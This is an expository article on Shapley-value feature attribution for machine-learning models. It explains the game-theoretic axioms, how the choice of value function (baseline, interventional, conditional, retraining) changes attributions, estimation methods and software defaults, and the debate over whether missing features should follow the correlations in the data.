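# Shapley-value feature attribution as fair allocation: how the value function shapes attributions, fairness findings and privacy risks

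## What does it mean to divide a prediction fairly among features?

Shapley-value feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of machine-learning models. A model turns a list of features, such as an applicant's age, income and existing debts, into a number, such as a credit score, a probability of default, or a 1 for "approve" and a 0 for "refuse". An attribution method gives each feature a share of that number. Shapley methods calculate the shares with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who earned them. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) rank the rule among the leading approaches to attribution. They give the example of a loan decision, where the shares indicate how much each feature influenced the outcome for one applicant.

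Shapley wrote down a few conditions that a division ought to meet and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. People who apply the rule to models often cite this theorem as their justification.

### Games and coalitions

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v, called the characteristic function or value function. The function assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, which can be any subset of the players, including the empty set ∅ and N itself. This number is what the members of S can obtain together without the other players, and v(∅) = 0. The value function is the input from which the Shapley value is calculated.

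*Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, illustrates the value function v with students who share a taxi. Two of them would pay $15 and $8 for separate rides and $17 for a joint one, so their coalition is worth the $6 they save. If a third student makes the detour so long that sharing saves nothing, the coalition of three is worth 0. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The same player can have a large marginal contribution to one coalition and none to another.

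If each player receives the amount by which the full group's value would fall without that player, v(N) − v(N without i), the shares do not in general add up to v(N), as Hart (1990) points out in *Advances in Value Theory*. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give an extreme case in which the full group is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Removing any one player reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each of the n players has a marginal contribution of 1, and these contributions add up to n when there is only 1 to divide.

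Shapley's rule avoids this by averaging. Imagine the players entering a room one at a time, in random order, each receiving whatever he or she adds to the worth of those already inside. In any one order the payments add up to v(N), because each step starts where the previous one ended. A player's Shapley value, or share, is the average payment over all n! orders:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

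where P is the set of players who come before i in the order. One of the lecture-note examples is a vote among three parties with two, one and one seats, in which a bill needs three of the four seats. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one in four of the six possible orders, whenever it does not enter first, so its share is 2/3. Each small party gets 1/6. The large party holds half the seats and has two thirds of the power.

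Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i, which makes it possible to write the average as a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all S ⊆ N that do not contain i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders before i, the remaining players can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after i, and there are n! orders in total. As Datta, Sen and Zick explain in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, the weight on S is the probability of drawing S by choosing a size between 0 and n − 1 with equal probability, then choosing a coalition of that size with equal probability. Giving every coalition the same weight instead produces the Banzhaf index, from the study of voting power. Acharya and de Raaij observe that equal weights put nearly all the emphasis on coalitions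 of about half the players and very little on the very small and very large ones. In the vote above, equal weights would also give the parties 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4, more than there is to divide.

### The four axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Shapley justified his average axiomatically, by asking which properties a division should have and looking for the rules that satisfy them. The version now standard in textbooks has four such properties.

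- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the whole group. In symbols, φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy: a player who never changes the worth of any coalition gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
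- Additivity: when the same players play two games, a player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two. In symbols, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where the combined game gives each coalition S the worth v(S) + w(S).

By the 1953 theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule for assigning shares to every game on N that satisfies all of these. According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, Shapley's own list had three axioms, one fewer than the list here, with efficiency worded more strongly: if the worth of every coalition depends only on which members of some group T it contains, then the members of T must share exactly v(T). Applying this to T, and then to T plus one outsider, shows that the outsider gets 0, so the stronger wording already covers dummy players.

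A short argument shows why only one rule satisfies all the axioms. Take a group T and a game in which a coalition is worth c if it includes all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. Those shares must add up to c, so each member gets c divided by the size of T. The first three axioms therefore determine every share in this simple game. Every game is a sum of simple games of this kind, one for each possible T, with suitable positive or negative amounts c. By additivity, the shares in any game are the sums of the shares in its simple games, so they are uniquely determined too.

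That argument relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the four conditions to justify. Datta and colleagues find that it makes little intuitive sense for the influence of features. However, Hart describes a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young that replaces both additivity and dummy with the single requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves the Shapley value as the only candidate. A separate dispute is whether conditions designed for people who share money suit the features of a model at all.

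### From players to features

To apply the rule to a model f, let the features be the players. Let x be the input to explain, such as one loan applicant's data, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are available, minus the reference value, which is its output when no features are available. The empty coalition is then worth 0, as the theory requires, and the full set of features is worth the prediction minus the reference value. By efficiency, the shares add up to that difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the reference value.

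The calculation divides the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the features. If an applicant scores 700 and the reference value is 650, it divides 50 points. Some shares may be negative. For example, income might add 80 points while debts subtract 30.

A model with two features illustrates the procedure. The model approves an applicant (output 1) only if the applicant is older and has a high income, and refuses everyone else (output 0). The applicant in question meets both conditions. Each missing feature is replaced with the value from a comparison person who meets neither. With both features missing, the output is 0. It is still 0 with only the applicant's age, because the comparison person's income is low, and with only the applicant's income, because the comparison person is not older. With both of the applicant's values, the output is 1. Hence v(∅) = v({age})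 = v({income}) = 0 and v({age, income}) = 1.

| Order of joining | Marginal contribution of age | Marginal contribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | 1 |
| Income, then age | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the share) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The coalition formula gives the same answer, since both weights are 1/2 when n = 2. The answer also follows directly from symmetry and efficiency, because the two features are interchangeable and their attributions must sum to 1.

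Datta and colleagues use this classifier to argue that testing features one at a time is a poor way to measure influence. In their version, the person is young and has a low income. Changing both features would reverse the refusal, but changing either one alone would not, so a one-at-a-time test would show no influence for age or income. The problem is common outside toy examples. Datta and colleagues also trained a classifier on a standard dataset for predicting income and replaced each person's features one at a time with random values. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single replacement changed the outcome. A rule that considers every coalition detects influence that appears only when several features change together.

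At the opposite extreme, some models have no interactions. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, and missing features again take the comparison person's values, then each feature adds its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison value, whenever it joins. For example, if income has a weight of 2 points per thousand dollars, the applicant earns $40,000 and the comparison person earns $30,000, income's share is 20 points in every order. Averaging over orders matters only when features interact or when, under some other way of filling in missing features, one feature carries information about another. Calculating the exact average also takes a lot of computation. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions and thirty form more than a billion, so analysts usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

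Statisticians were averaging over orders before anyone connected the practice with game theory. When the explanatory variables in a linear regression are correlated, how much variation each one explains depends on the order in which the analyst adds them, so Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980 to average over all orders. Researchers in several fields then reinvented the idea, as Grömping recounts in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, reached it through the Shapley value. They divided R², the proportion of variation that a regression explains across a whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, divided single predictions instead and used sampling to keep the computation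 manageable. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, also started from axioms but arrived at a different measure, which counts how often a change in one feature changes the classification. They dropped additivity because it would have forced every influence to zero in their setting, where features can have many values and relabelling those values must make no difference. Two of them returned to the Shapley value in the 2016 paper on Quantitative Input Influence. A year later Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that six existing explanation methods all express a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, and that among explanations of this form only Shapley values meet three conditions close to Young's.

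### Fair to features, fair to people

Jackson and colleagues introduce fair division by remarking that what counts as fair depends on the definition, and the Shapley axioms are one definition. A bad division wrongs somebody when the players are business partners, but not when they are columns in a dataset. A "fair" feature attribution is simply one that follows the axioms.

Dividing credit fairly among features is different from treating people fairly. Suppose a lender's model approves every man and refuses every woman, whatever their finances. If a refused woman is compared with an approved man, the Shapley calculation assigns the entire difference of −1 to sex and 0 to every other feature. This division satisfies all four axioms, even though the model discriminates against women.

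The two senses of fairness are easy to confuse. In their 2015 paper, Datta and colleagues suggest that a classifier can be considered fair if certain features have low influence, and that high influence for gender may indicate discrimination. The axioms don't justify this inference from features' shares to the treatment of people, so it needs a separate argument.

Such an argument needs a definition of fair treatment, and the usual definitions start from a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race that should not put people at a disadvantage. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode may for race. Datta and colleagues note in their work on Quantitative Input Influence that, because of proxies, withholding the protected attribute from a model is not enough to prevent discrimination.

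Demographic parity holds when a model makes favourable decisions at the same rate in each group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, or between the groups' average outputs if the model produces scores. With approval rates of 50% for men and 30% for women, the gap is 20 percentage points. Under the related "80% rule" in American employment practice, the selection rate for a protected group should be at least four fifths of the rate for others. In this example the ratio is 60%, which falls short. Datta and colleagues chose the difference because the ratio becomes unstable when few people in either group get a favourable decision.

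Equalised odds also takes outcomes into account. It requires groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and equal approval rates among those who would default. The two standards can conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, and that a model with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. The model satisfies equalised odds but has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. A lender could close the gap by approving some women who would default or refusing some men who would repay, but either would violate equalised odds. Neither standard uses shares, coalitions or v. Both concern the pattern of decisions across people, so an analyst can check them without explaining any individual prediction.

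### What the theorem takes as given

Voting rules determine v in a parliament, and fares determine it for the taxi, but a credit model has no comparable rule. The model needs both an age and an income to produce any output, so somebody has to define its output "when only age is available", for instance by filling in a comparison person's income or by averaging over many people in a dataset. Acharya and de Raaij point out that each way of removing features creates a slightly different game with its own Shapley values.

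Sundararajan and Najmi trace the difficulty to having two functions where game theory had one. People want to explain the model f, but the Shapley formula operates on the value function v, and the axioms are conditions on how to divide v. The dummy axiom, for example, guarantees a share of zero to a feature that never changes v. It guarantees zero to a feature that f ignores only if v is defined so that such a feature never changes v.

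Even in the two-feature model, the shares depend on how the game is defined. Suppose the model and the applicant, who is older and has a high income, stay the same, but the comparison person is now older and has a low income. The reference value is still 0 and the total to divide is still 1. Filling in the applicant's age now changes nothing, because the comparison person is older too, so v({age}) = 0. The applicant's income alone is enough for approval, so v({income}) = 1. Income therefore contributes 1 in both orders, which raises its share from one half to 1 and lowers the share of age from one half to 0. Each division is the Shapley value of its own game, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between the games.

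## What is a group of features worth when the others are missing?

There are several ways to define a model's output when some features are missing, and each gives a different value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based explanations.

A model with two features, x₁ and x₂, shows how far the definitions diverge. Its output is f = x₁, so changing x₂ never changes the output. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. x₁ could be income and x₂ spending, each measured in standard deviations from the average. The person whose prediction we want to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the prediction is 1.

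### Four definitions of "missing"

Let S be the coalition of known features, R the remaining features, and x_S the person's values for the features in S.

Retraining discards the missing features and trains a new model on the others:

v(S) = f_S(x_S)

where f_S is the model that the same training procedure produces from the features in S alone. This requires the original training data, including the outcomes, and one new model for every coalition. Lipovetsky and Conklin retrained regressions in this way to divide R², and Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained classifiers in their first work on single predictions, before they turned to methods that leave the model as it is. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, object that the retrained models may have little to do with the original one, which makes it unsatisfying to call the result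 an explanation of that model.

The baseline value function keeps the model and takes the missing values from one fixed comparison input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The age and income example above used this definition. It needs only the model and b, and it involves no estimation, since each coalition's worth is a single model output. However, the attributions depend on the choice of b. An input of all zeros is common. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example in which a man's gender gets a share of 0 if the dataset codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes women as 0, although the two models are equivalent.

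The interventional value function replaces the single comparison input with reference data and averages:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here X_R stands for the missing features of a randomly drawn person. The analyst takes each row of the reference data, replaces the features in S with the values of the person whose prediction is being explained, runs the model, and averages the outputs. Each row supplies all the missing features together, so the procedure preserves the correlations among them and breaks only their link with the known features. A stricter variant draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the links among the missing features. Each row defines a baseline game, and the interventional game is the average of these games. By additivity, a feature's interventional share is therefore the average of its baseline shares over the reference data.

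The conditional value function preserves the link between known and missing features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

A group of features can be valued at the model's average output among people who share the known values. If someone is known to be two metres tall, the missing weight is drawn from people of that height. Calculating this average requires the model and the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones. No dataset supplies these distributions directly.

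Much confusion about the word "SHAP" comes from the last two definitions. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional formula, then suggested treating the features as independent to make the calculation practical, which turns the conditional formula into the interventional one. The two can differ when features are not actually independent, and software called SHAP can return either. Researchers have also proposed a causal value function, in which the missing features respond to the known ones according to an assumed causal graph.

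### The coalition values side by side

Two features form four coalitions. The table lists the worth of each before subtracting the reference value v(∅). Subtracting it would shift all four numbers in a row equally and leave every marginal contribution unchanged. The numbers in the retraining row hold if the outcome in the training data was x₁ plus random noise, which makes f = x₁ the best possible model.

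| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Baseline, b = (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Under all four definitions, the person's prediction is 1 and knowing x₁ is enough to reach it. The baseline row differs because it starts from the comparison person's output of −1, which leaves 2 points to divide, and x₁ gets both.

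The interventional and conditional rows differ in one cell, the worth of x₂ alone. Under the interventional definition, x₁ is drawn from the whole population whatever x₂ is, and its average is 0. Under the conditional definition, x₁ is drawn only from people with x₂ = 1. With a correlation of 0.8, those people are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in x₁, so v({2}) = 0.8. If x₂ joins first, it contributes 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for x₁. If x₁ joins first, it contributes 1 and leaves nothing for x₂. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 of the prediction and gives x₂, which the model ignores, (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

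Retraining matches the conditional row only because f is the best possible model of the outcome. Suppose instead that the outcome is 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus noise, and that the training procedure keeps only the single most predictive feature. It picks x₁, and the best prediction from x₁ alone is again x₁, because 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. The model is still f = x₁, so its baseline, interventional and conditional shares don't change. But a model trained on x₂ alone now predicts 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the retraining shares become 0.51 and 0.49. Retraining measures the information the features contain about the outcome, including information that the model being explained doesn't use.

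### Linear models, and why correlated features share credit

In a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, a feature's baseline share is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the comparison value, as in the earlier income example. The interventional share is the average of these baseline shares over the reference data, so μᵢ, the average of feature i, takes the place of the comparison value:

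φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

In the two-feature example, this gives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 for x₁ and 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 for x₂. For a linear model, therefore, comparing with the average person gives the same attributions as averaging over all people, but for other models the results generally differ.

In the conditional game, a feature that joins also changes the expected values of the features that are still missing. Its marginal contribution therefore includes part of what those features would have added later. With correlation ρ in place of 0.8, the shares in the two-feature example are

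φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂ = ρx₂/2

For the person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the unused feature's share rises from 0 at ρ = 0 towards one half as ρ approaches 1. The share can also be negative. Someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 has the same prediction, but at ρ = 0.8 the shares are 1.4 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂, because knowing only that x₂ is low would lower the expected value of x₁.

As in the proof of the uniqueness theorem, the conditional game can be decomposed into a sum of simple games: one in which x₁ is worth 1, one in which x₂ is worth 0.8, and one in which the pair is worth −0.8. The negative term corrects for counting the shared information twice. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls such an overlap a redundant interaction, in contrast to a synergistic one, where two features matter more together than apart. The Shapley value splits both kinds equally among the features involved, so each feature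 here receives −0.4, leaving 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂.

When the model uses both correlated features, the conditional formula moves their shares towards each other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulates the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ for a person with the value 1 in every feature and a population average of 0. With independent features, the conditional shares are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the interventional ones. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional shares are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

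Chen, Janizek and colleagues also tried this on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional share of body mass index was zero for everyone. When they added it as a player in the conditional game, it received substantial shares, and the other features' shares became relatively smaller. The conditional version can credit any measured variable, so its shares also depend on which variables the analyst includes. The two camps mainly disagree about whether an explanation should credit features the model doesn't use.

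### Exact matches and sparse data

In the two-feature example, the conditional distribution follows from the stated correlation. With real data, an analyst has to estimate a conditional distribution for every coalition except the empty and full ones, which makes 2ⁿ − 2 distributions for n features.

The most direct method uses no statistical model. It averages the model's output over the people in the dataset who match the person in question on every known feature. With enough data this gives the right answer, and it works tolerably for a few yes-or-no features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it fails when features are continuous. If nobody else in the data shares this person's exact value for any feature, such as income or blood pressure, then learning any one feature leaves the person as the only match. Every coalition except the empty one is then worth f(x). Whichever feature joins first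 receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the others receive nothing. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so all shares are equal, whatever the model does. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ would each get 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested exact matching on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model used only three of the features, yet the other seven also received non-zero shares. The shares varied between features because some patients had values in common. The researchers point out that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data would destroy those matches and make all ten shares identical.

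The usual remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi counted patients as matching if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each known feature. The shares changed with this tolerance, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose it. Kjersti Aas and colleagues developed a smoother version that weights each person in the data by closeness on the known features. It keeps the closest people until they account for, say, 95% of the total weight, and takes only the missing features' values from them.

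The shares depend heavily on the width of the band. In the running example, with the person included in the data, an extremely narrow band gives shares of 0.5 and 0.5. A band so wide that everybody counts as similar gives the interventional shares of 1 and 0. The correct conditional shares, 0.6 and 0.4, lie between these two results, but with real data nobody knows where in that range the correct shares are. More features make the problem worse, because few people are close to anyone else on many features at once.

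### Modelling the missing features

The alternative is to fit a statistical model of how the features depend on one another. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared most of the available options.

The simplest assumes that the features jointly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The analyst then needs only their means μ and covariances Σ, and the expected values of the missing features are

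E[X_R | X_S = x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where Σ_RS holds the covariances between missing and known features and Σ_SS those among the known ones. In the running example this is 0 + 0.8 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.8. For a linear model, inserting these expected values into f gives v(S) directly. For other models the analyst draws many samples of the missing features from the conditional distribution and averages the outputs.

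Incomes and debts are rarely normally distributed, and a Gaussian copula removes the assumption that each feature is. A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. The method converts every feature to a normal scale by rank, so the median income becomes 0. It then samples the missing features on that scale with the Gaussian formula and converts the samples back to dollars or years. It can handle any continuous distribution, but according to *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021), it can capture only limited kinds of dependence. For example, it would misrepresent two features that are almost unrelated for most people and move together only at the extremes. The paper proposes vine copulas, which build the joint distribution from many flexible pairwise copulas.

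Other methods learn from data how features depend on each other, without assuming a form for the dependence. They also accept categorical features such as occupation, which the Gaussian and copula methods cannot handle without recoding. One method grows a decision tree for each coalition to group people by their known features, then samples the missing values from the group of the person being explained. Another trains a single neural network, a variational autoencoder, to fill in the missing features for any coalition.

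Regression avoids sampling. The conditional expectation is the prediction of f(X) from X_S with the smallest mean squared error, so an analyst can run the original model on all the training data and train a regression to predict its outputs from the features in S. This resembles retraining, except that the regression predicts the model's output instead of the real outcome. In the example where retraining gave x₂ alone a worth of 0.98, such a regression would still give 0.8. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition or a single one for all of them, with extra inputs to indicate which features are missing. A single regression needs a copy of the training data for every coalition. With 1,000 people, that makes 254,000 rows for 8 features and more than 65 million for 16.

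Olsen and colleagues found that the Gaussian and similar methods were the most accurate in simulations where their assumptions held, or nearly held. When the data's distribution is unknown, they recommend either a learned sampler or a regression of the same type as the model being explained, such as a random forest for a tree-based model. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, added TabPFN to the comparison. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, and it makes predictions for a new table without further training. It gave the best results on three of five real datasets. On the other two, where the model being explained was tree-based, it did slightly worse than tree-based regressions.

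Outside simulations there are no true conditional shares to compare with, so Olsen and Christensen scored each method by how closely its coalition values predict f(x). The true conditional expectation would have the lowest possible error on this test. On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, whose features have an average correlation of 0.89, the best version of TabPFN had an error of 1.14. Sampling the missing features without regard to the known ones, as the interventional definition does, had an error of 8.68. The score doesn't measure which definition gives the better explanation, since it takes the conditional one as its target, but it does show that an interventional calculation is a very poor estimate of conditional shares when features are strongly correlated.

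### What current software computes

Most popular packages compute interventional shares if the user supplies reference data. The most widely used is the Python package SHAP, which reached version 0.52.0 in May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). Its KernelExplainer tool works with any model and, according to SHAP's documentation, simulates a missing feature by inserting the values from the reference data. If the reference data have only one row, the result is a baseline calculation.

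For models made of decision trees, the definition depends on how the user calls the function. SHAP's current default setting, "auto", computes interventional shares if the user passes reference data and "tree-path-dependent" shares otherwise. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, describes the interventional version as the default in recent releases, which is accurate only when the user passes reference data. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, uses the path-dependent mode by default.

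The path-dependent method needs no reference data because the trees store how many training examples went down each branch. At a split on a known feature, it follows the person's branch. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by those counts. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify this as a biased approximation to the conditional value function. The bias can be large. In the running example, a tree that reproduces f = x₁ has no splits on x₂, so v({2}) is the average output, 0. The shares are therefore 1 and 0, as in the interventional game, rather than 0.6 and 0.4. In trees that split on both features, the result depends partly on which split comes first.

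For linear models, SHAP computes each feature's share as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) when it treats the features as independent. Users who want conditional shares have to select the Impute masker. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* states that the option that accounts for correlations assumes normally distributed features.

The *Kernel SHAP* function in the R package kernelshap also fills in missing features from reference data, using 200 rows by default. The R package shapr is the main exception to this interventional approach, and Gnasso notes that it offers a broad range of conditional estimators. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" for the same model may therefore have divided the prediction among the features by different rules, without either deliberately choosing one.

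### What each version costs

Every definition requires a value for each coalition, but the work per coalition differs. With ten features, an exact baseline calculation runs the model 1,024 times to explain one person's prediction, once per coalition. An interventional calculation with 200 reference rows runs it about 200,000 times. A conditional calculation must first estimate the missing features for 1,022 coalitions, and retraining requires 1,022 additional models.

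Sampling reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. KernelExplainer uses weighted regression to find the shares that best reproduce the coalition values as sums, so that v(S) is approximately φ₀ plus the shares of the features in S. With the right weights and every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. By default, it uses 2,048 evaluations plus two per feature. That is enough to cover every coalition of ten features, but thirty features have more than a billion coalitions and get only 2,108 evaluations. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling methods on models whose exact baseline shares they could calculate. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of this regression that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest. With 280 features, methods that concentrate samples on the features with the most variable marginal contributions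 did better.

Some types of model have shortcuts for calculating exact shares. Interventional shares for a linear model take one multiplication per feature. For tree models, Interventional TreeSHAP calculates exact shares in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of reference rows. SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 reference rows.

Conditional shares have no comparable shortcut in general. Even for a linear model with normally distributed features, the exact calculation involves every coalition. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that the calculation over coalitions doesn't depend on whose prediction is being explained, so an analyst can do it once, exactly or by sampling, and then quickly explain the predictions for any number of people.

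Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that the gap is fundamental for some models. For linear regression, single decision trees and sets of trees that predict a number, baseline and interventional shares can be calculated in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially as features are added. Calculating conditional shares from the distribution in a dataset is NP-hard for the same models, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. For sets of trees that classify by majority vote, and for several kinds of neural network, even baseline shares are intractable in the worst case.

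Computing conditional shares can take from less than a second to weeks. On the abalone data with seven features, fitting a linear regression for every coalition took 0.3 seconds, but its error was about 50% larger than TabPFN's. With an eighth feature, TabPFN took about 4 minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for the best earlier method. In the largest test, Olsen and Christensen explained predictions for 162 people in a census dataset with 14 features and 16,384 coalitions. TabPFN took about three days, and a slightly more accurate tree-based method took 35 days. These times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors. A lighter setting of TabPFN finished the census data in about 11 hours with almost the same error.

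## Should missing features follow the correlations in the data?

If a model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses, the feature's interventional share is 0, but its conditional share can be large, like the 0.4 in the earlier example. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which answer is right.

### The case for setting inputs independently

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's real traits from the numbers a model receives. An applicant's real income is correlated with spending, age and occupation, but the number in the income field affects the output only through the model. Anyone can type a different income into that field, leave the other fields alone and see what the model returns. They consider this the right experiment for finding out what an input contributes.

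In causal inference, the notation do(X_S = x_S) means that somebody sets the features in S to the values x_S, as opposed to merely observing those values. Typing a number into the income field provides no information about the other fields, so the missing features keep the joint distribution they have in the whole population:

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Its derivation's only causal assumption is that the inputs cause the output, and it holds whatever the causal relations among the real traits. Janzing and colleagues conclude that treating the features as independent, which Lundberg and Lee did as a practical shortcut, gives the correct definition, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

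A simple example has two yes-or-no features that always agree. Half the population has 0 for both and half has 1 for both, and the model is f = x₁. For a person with two 1s, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide. The interventional calculation gives all of it to x₁. The conditional calculation gives 0.25 to each feature, because knowing either one reveals the other. A non-zero conditional share is therefore no evidence that the model depends on a feature. If someone reads that x₂ raised their score and changes only x₂, their score will stay the same.

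### The case for following the correlations

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start from the idea that v(S) should represent the best guess of the prediction from the features in S alone. That guess is the conditional expectation given those features. Filling in the missing features independently only approximates it, and the approximation is poor when features are correlated.

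The choice can reverse the direction of a feature's attributed effect. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features summarising a year of account balances and transactions, and sorted the correlated features into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted probability of default the most in the conditional calculation and lowered it the most in the independent one.

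Early tests by both sides measured errors against the definition each side favored, so they can't show which definition is better. For linear models, Janzing and colleagues used each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional share. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional shares. In one of their simulations with ten skewed features, the average error was 1.182 for independent filling and 0.199 for the best conditional estimate, a gap that reflects how far apart the two definitions are. Aas and colleagues also write that a non-zero share for a feature that doesn't influence the prediction would be "very odd", yet conditional shares produce this result whenever an unused feature is correlated with a used one.

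A stronger objection is that independent filling combines values from different people, which can create a person who cannot exist. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence, where nobody under 16 can have a licence. To find how much an adult's licence contributes on its own, the interventional calculation inserts the licence into every record in the reference data, including those of 14-year-olds, and averages the model's outputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

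Defenders of the interventional choice can reply that the model's output for impossible inputs is still part of its behaviour. The function f is defined for a licensed 14-year-old, and the software will return a score if a typing error creates such an entry. Rozenfeld, who favours the interventional side, considers impossible inputs a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and thinks analysts can often remedy it at least in part. The reply works if the question is what the program does with any entry, but it is less convincing if an adult applicant wants to know the reasons for a score, because the model's untested output for licensed 14-year-olds then affects the answer.

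To test explanations against a known right answer, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the record an outlier. A standard outlier detector identified every outlier correctly. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features did not get the five largest shares. With very little noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two thirds were. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate.

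The interventional method failed because mixing values from different records creates new outliers, which the detector then flags. An outlier detector is an extreme case, since it is built to detect broken correlations. But someone who asks why it flagged a transaction would still get the wrong features, which is a good reason to doubt that interventional shares are always the right way to explain a model.

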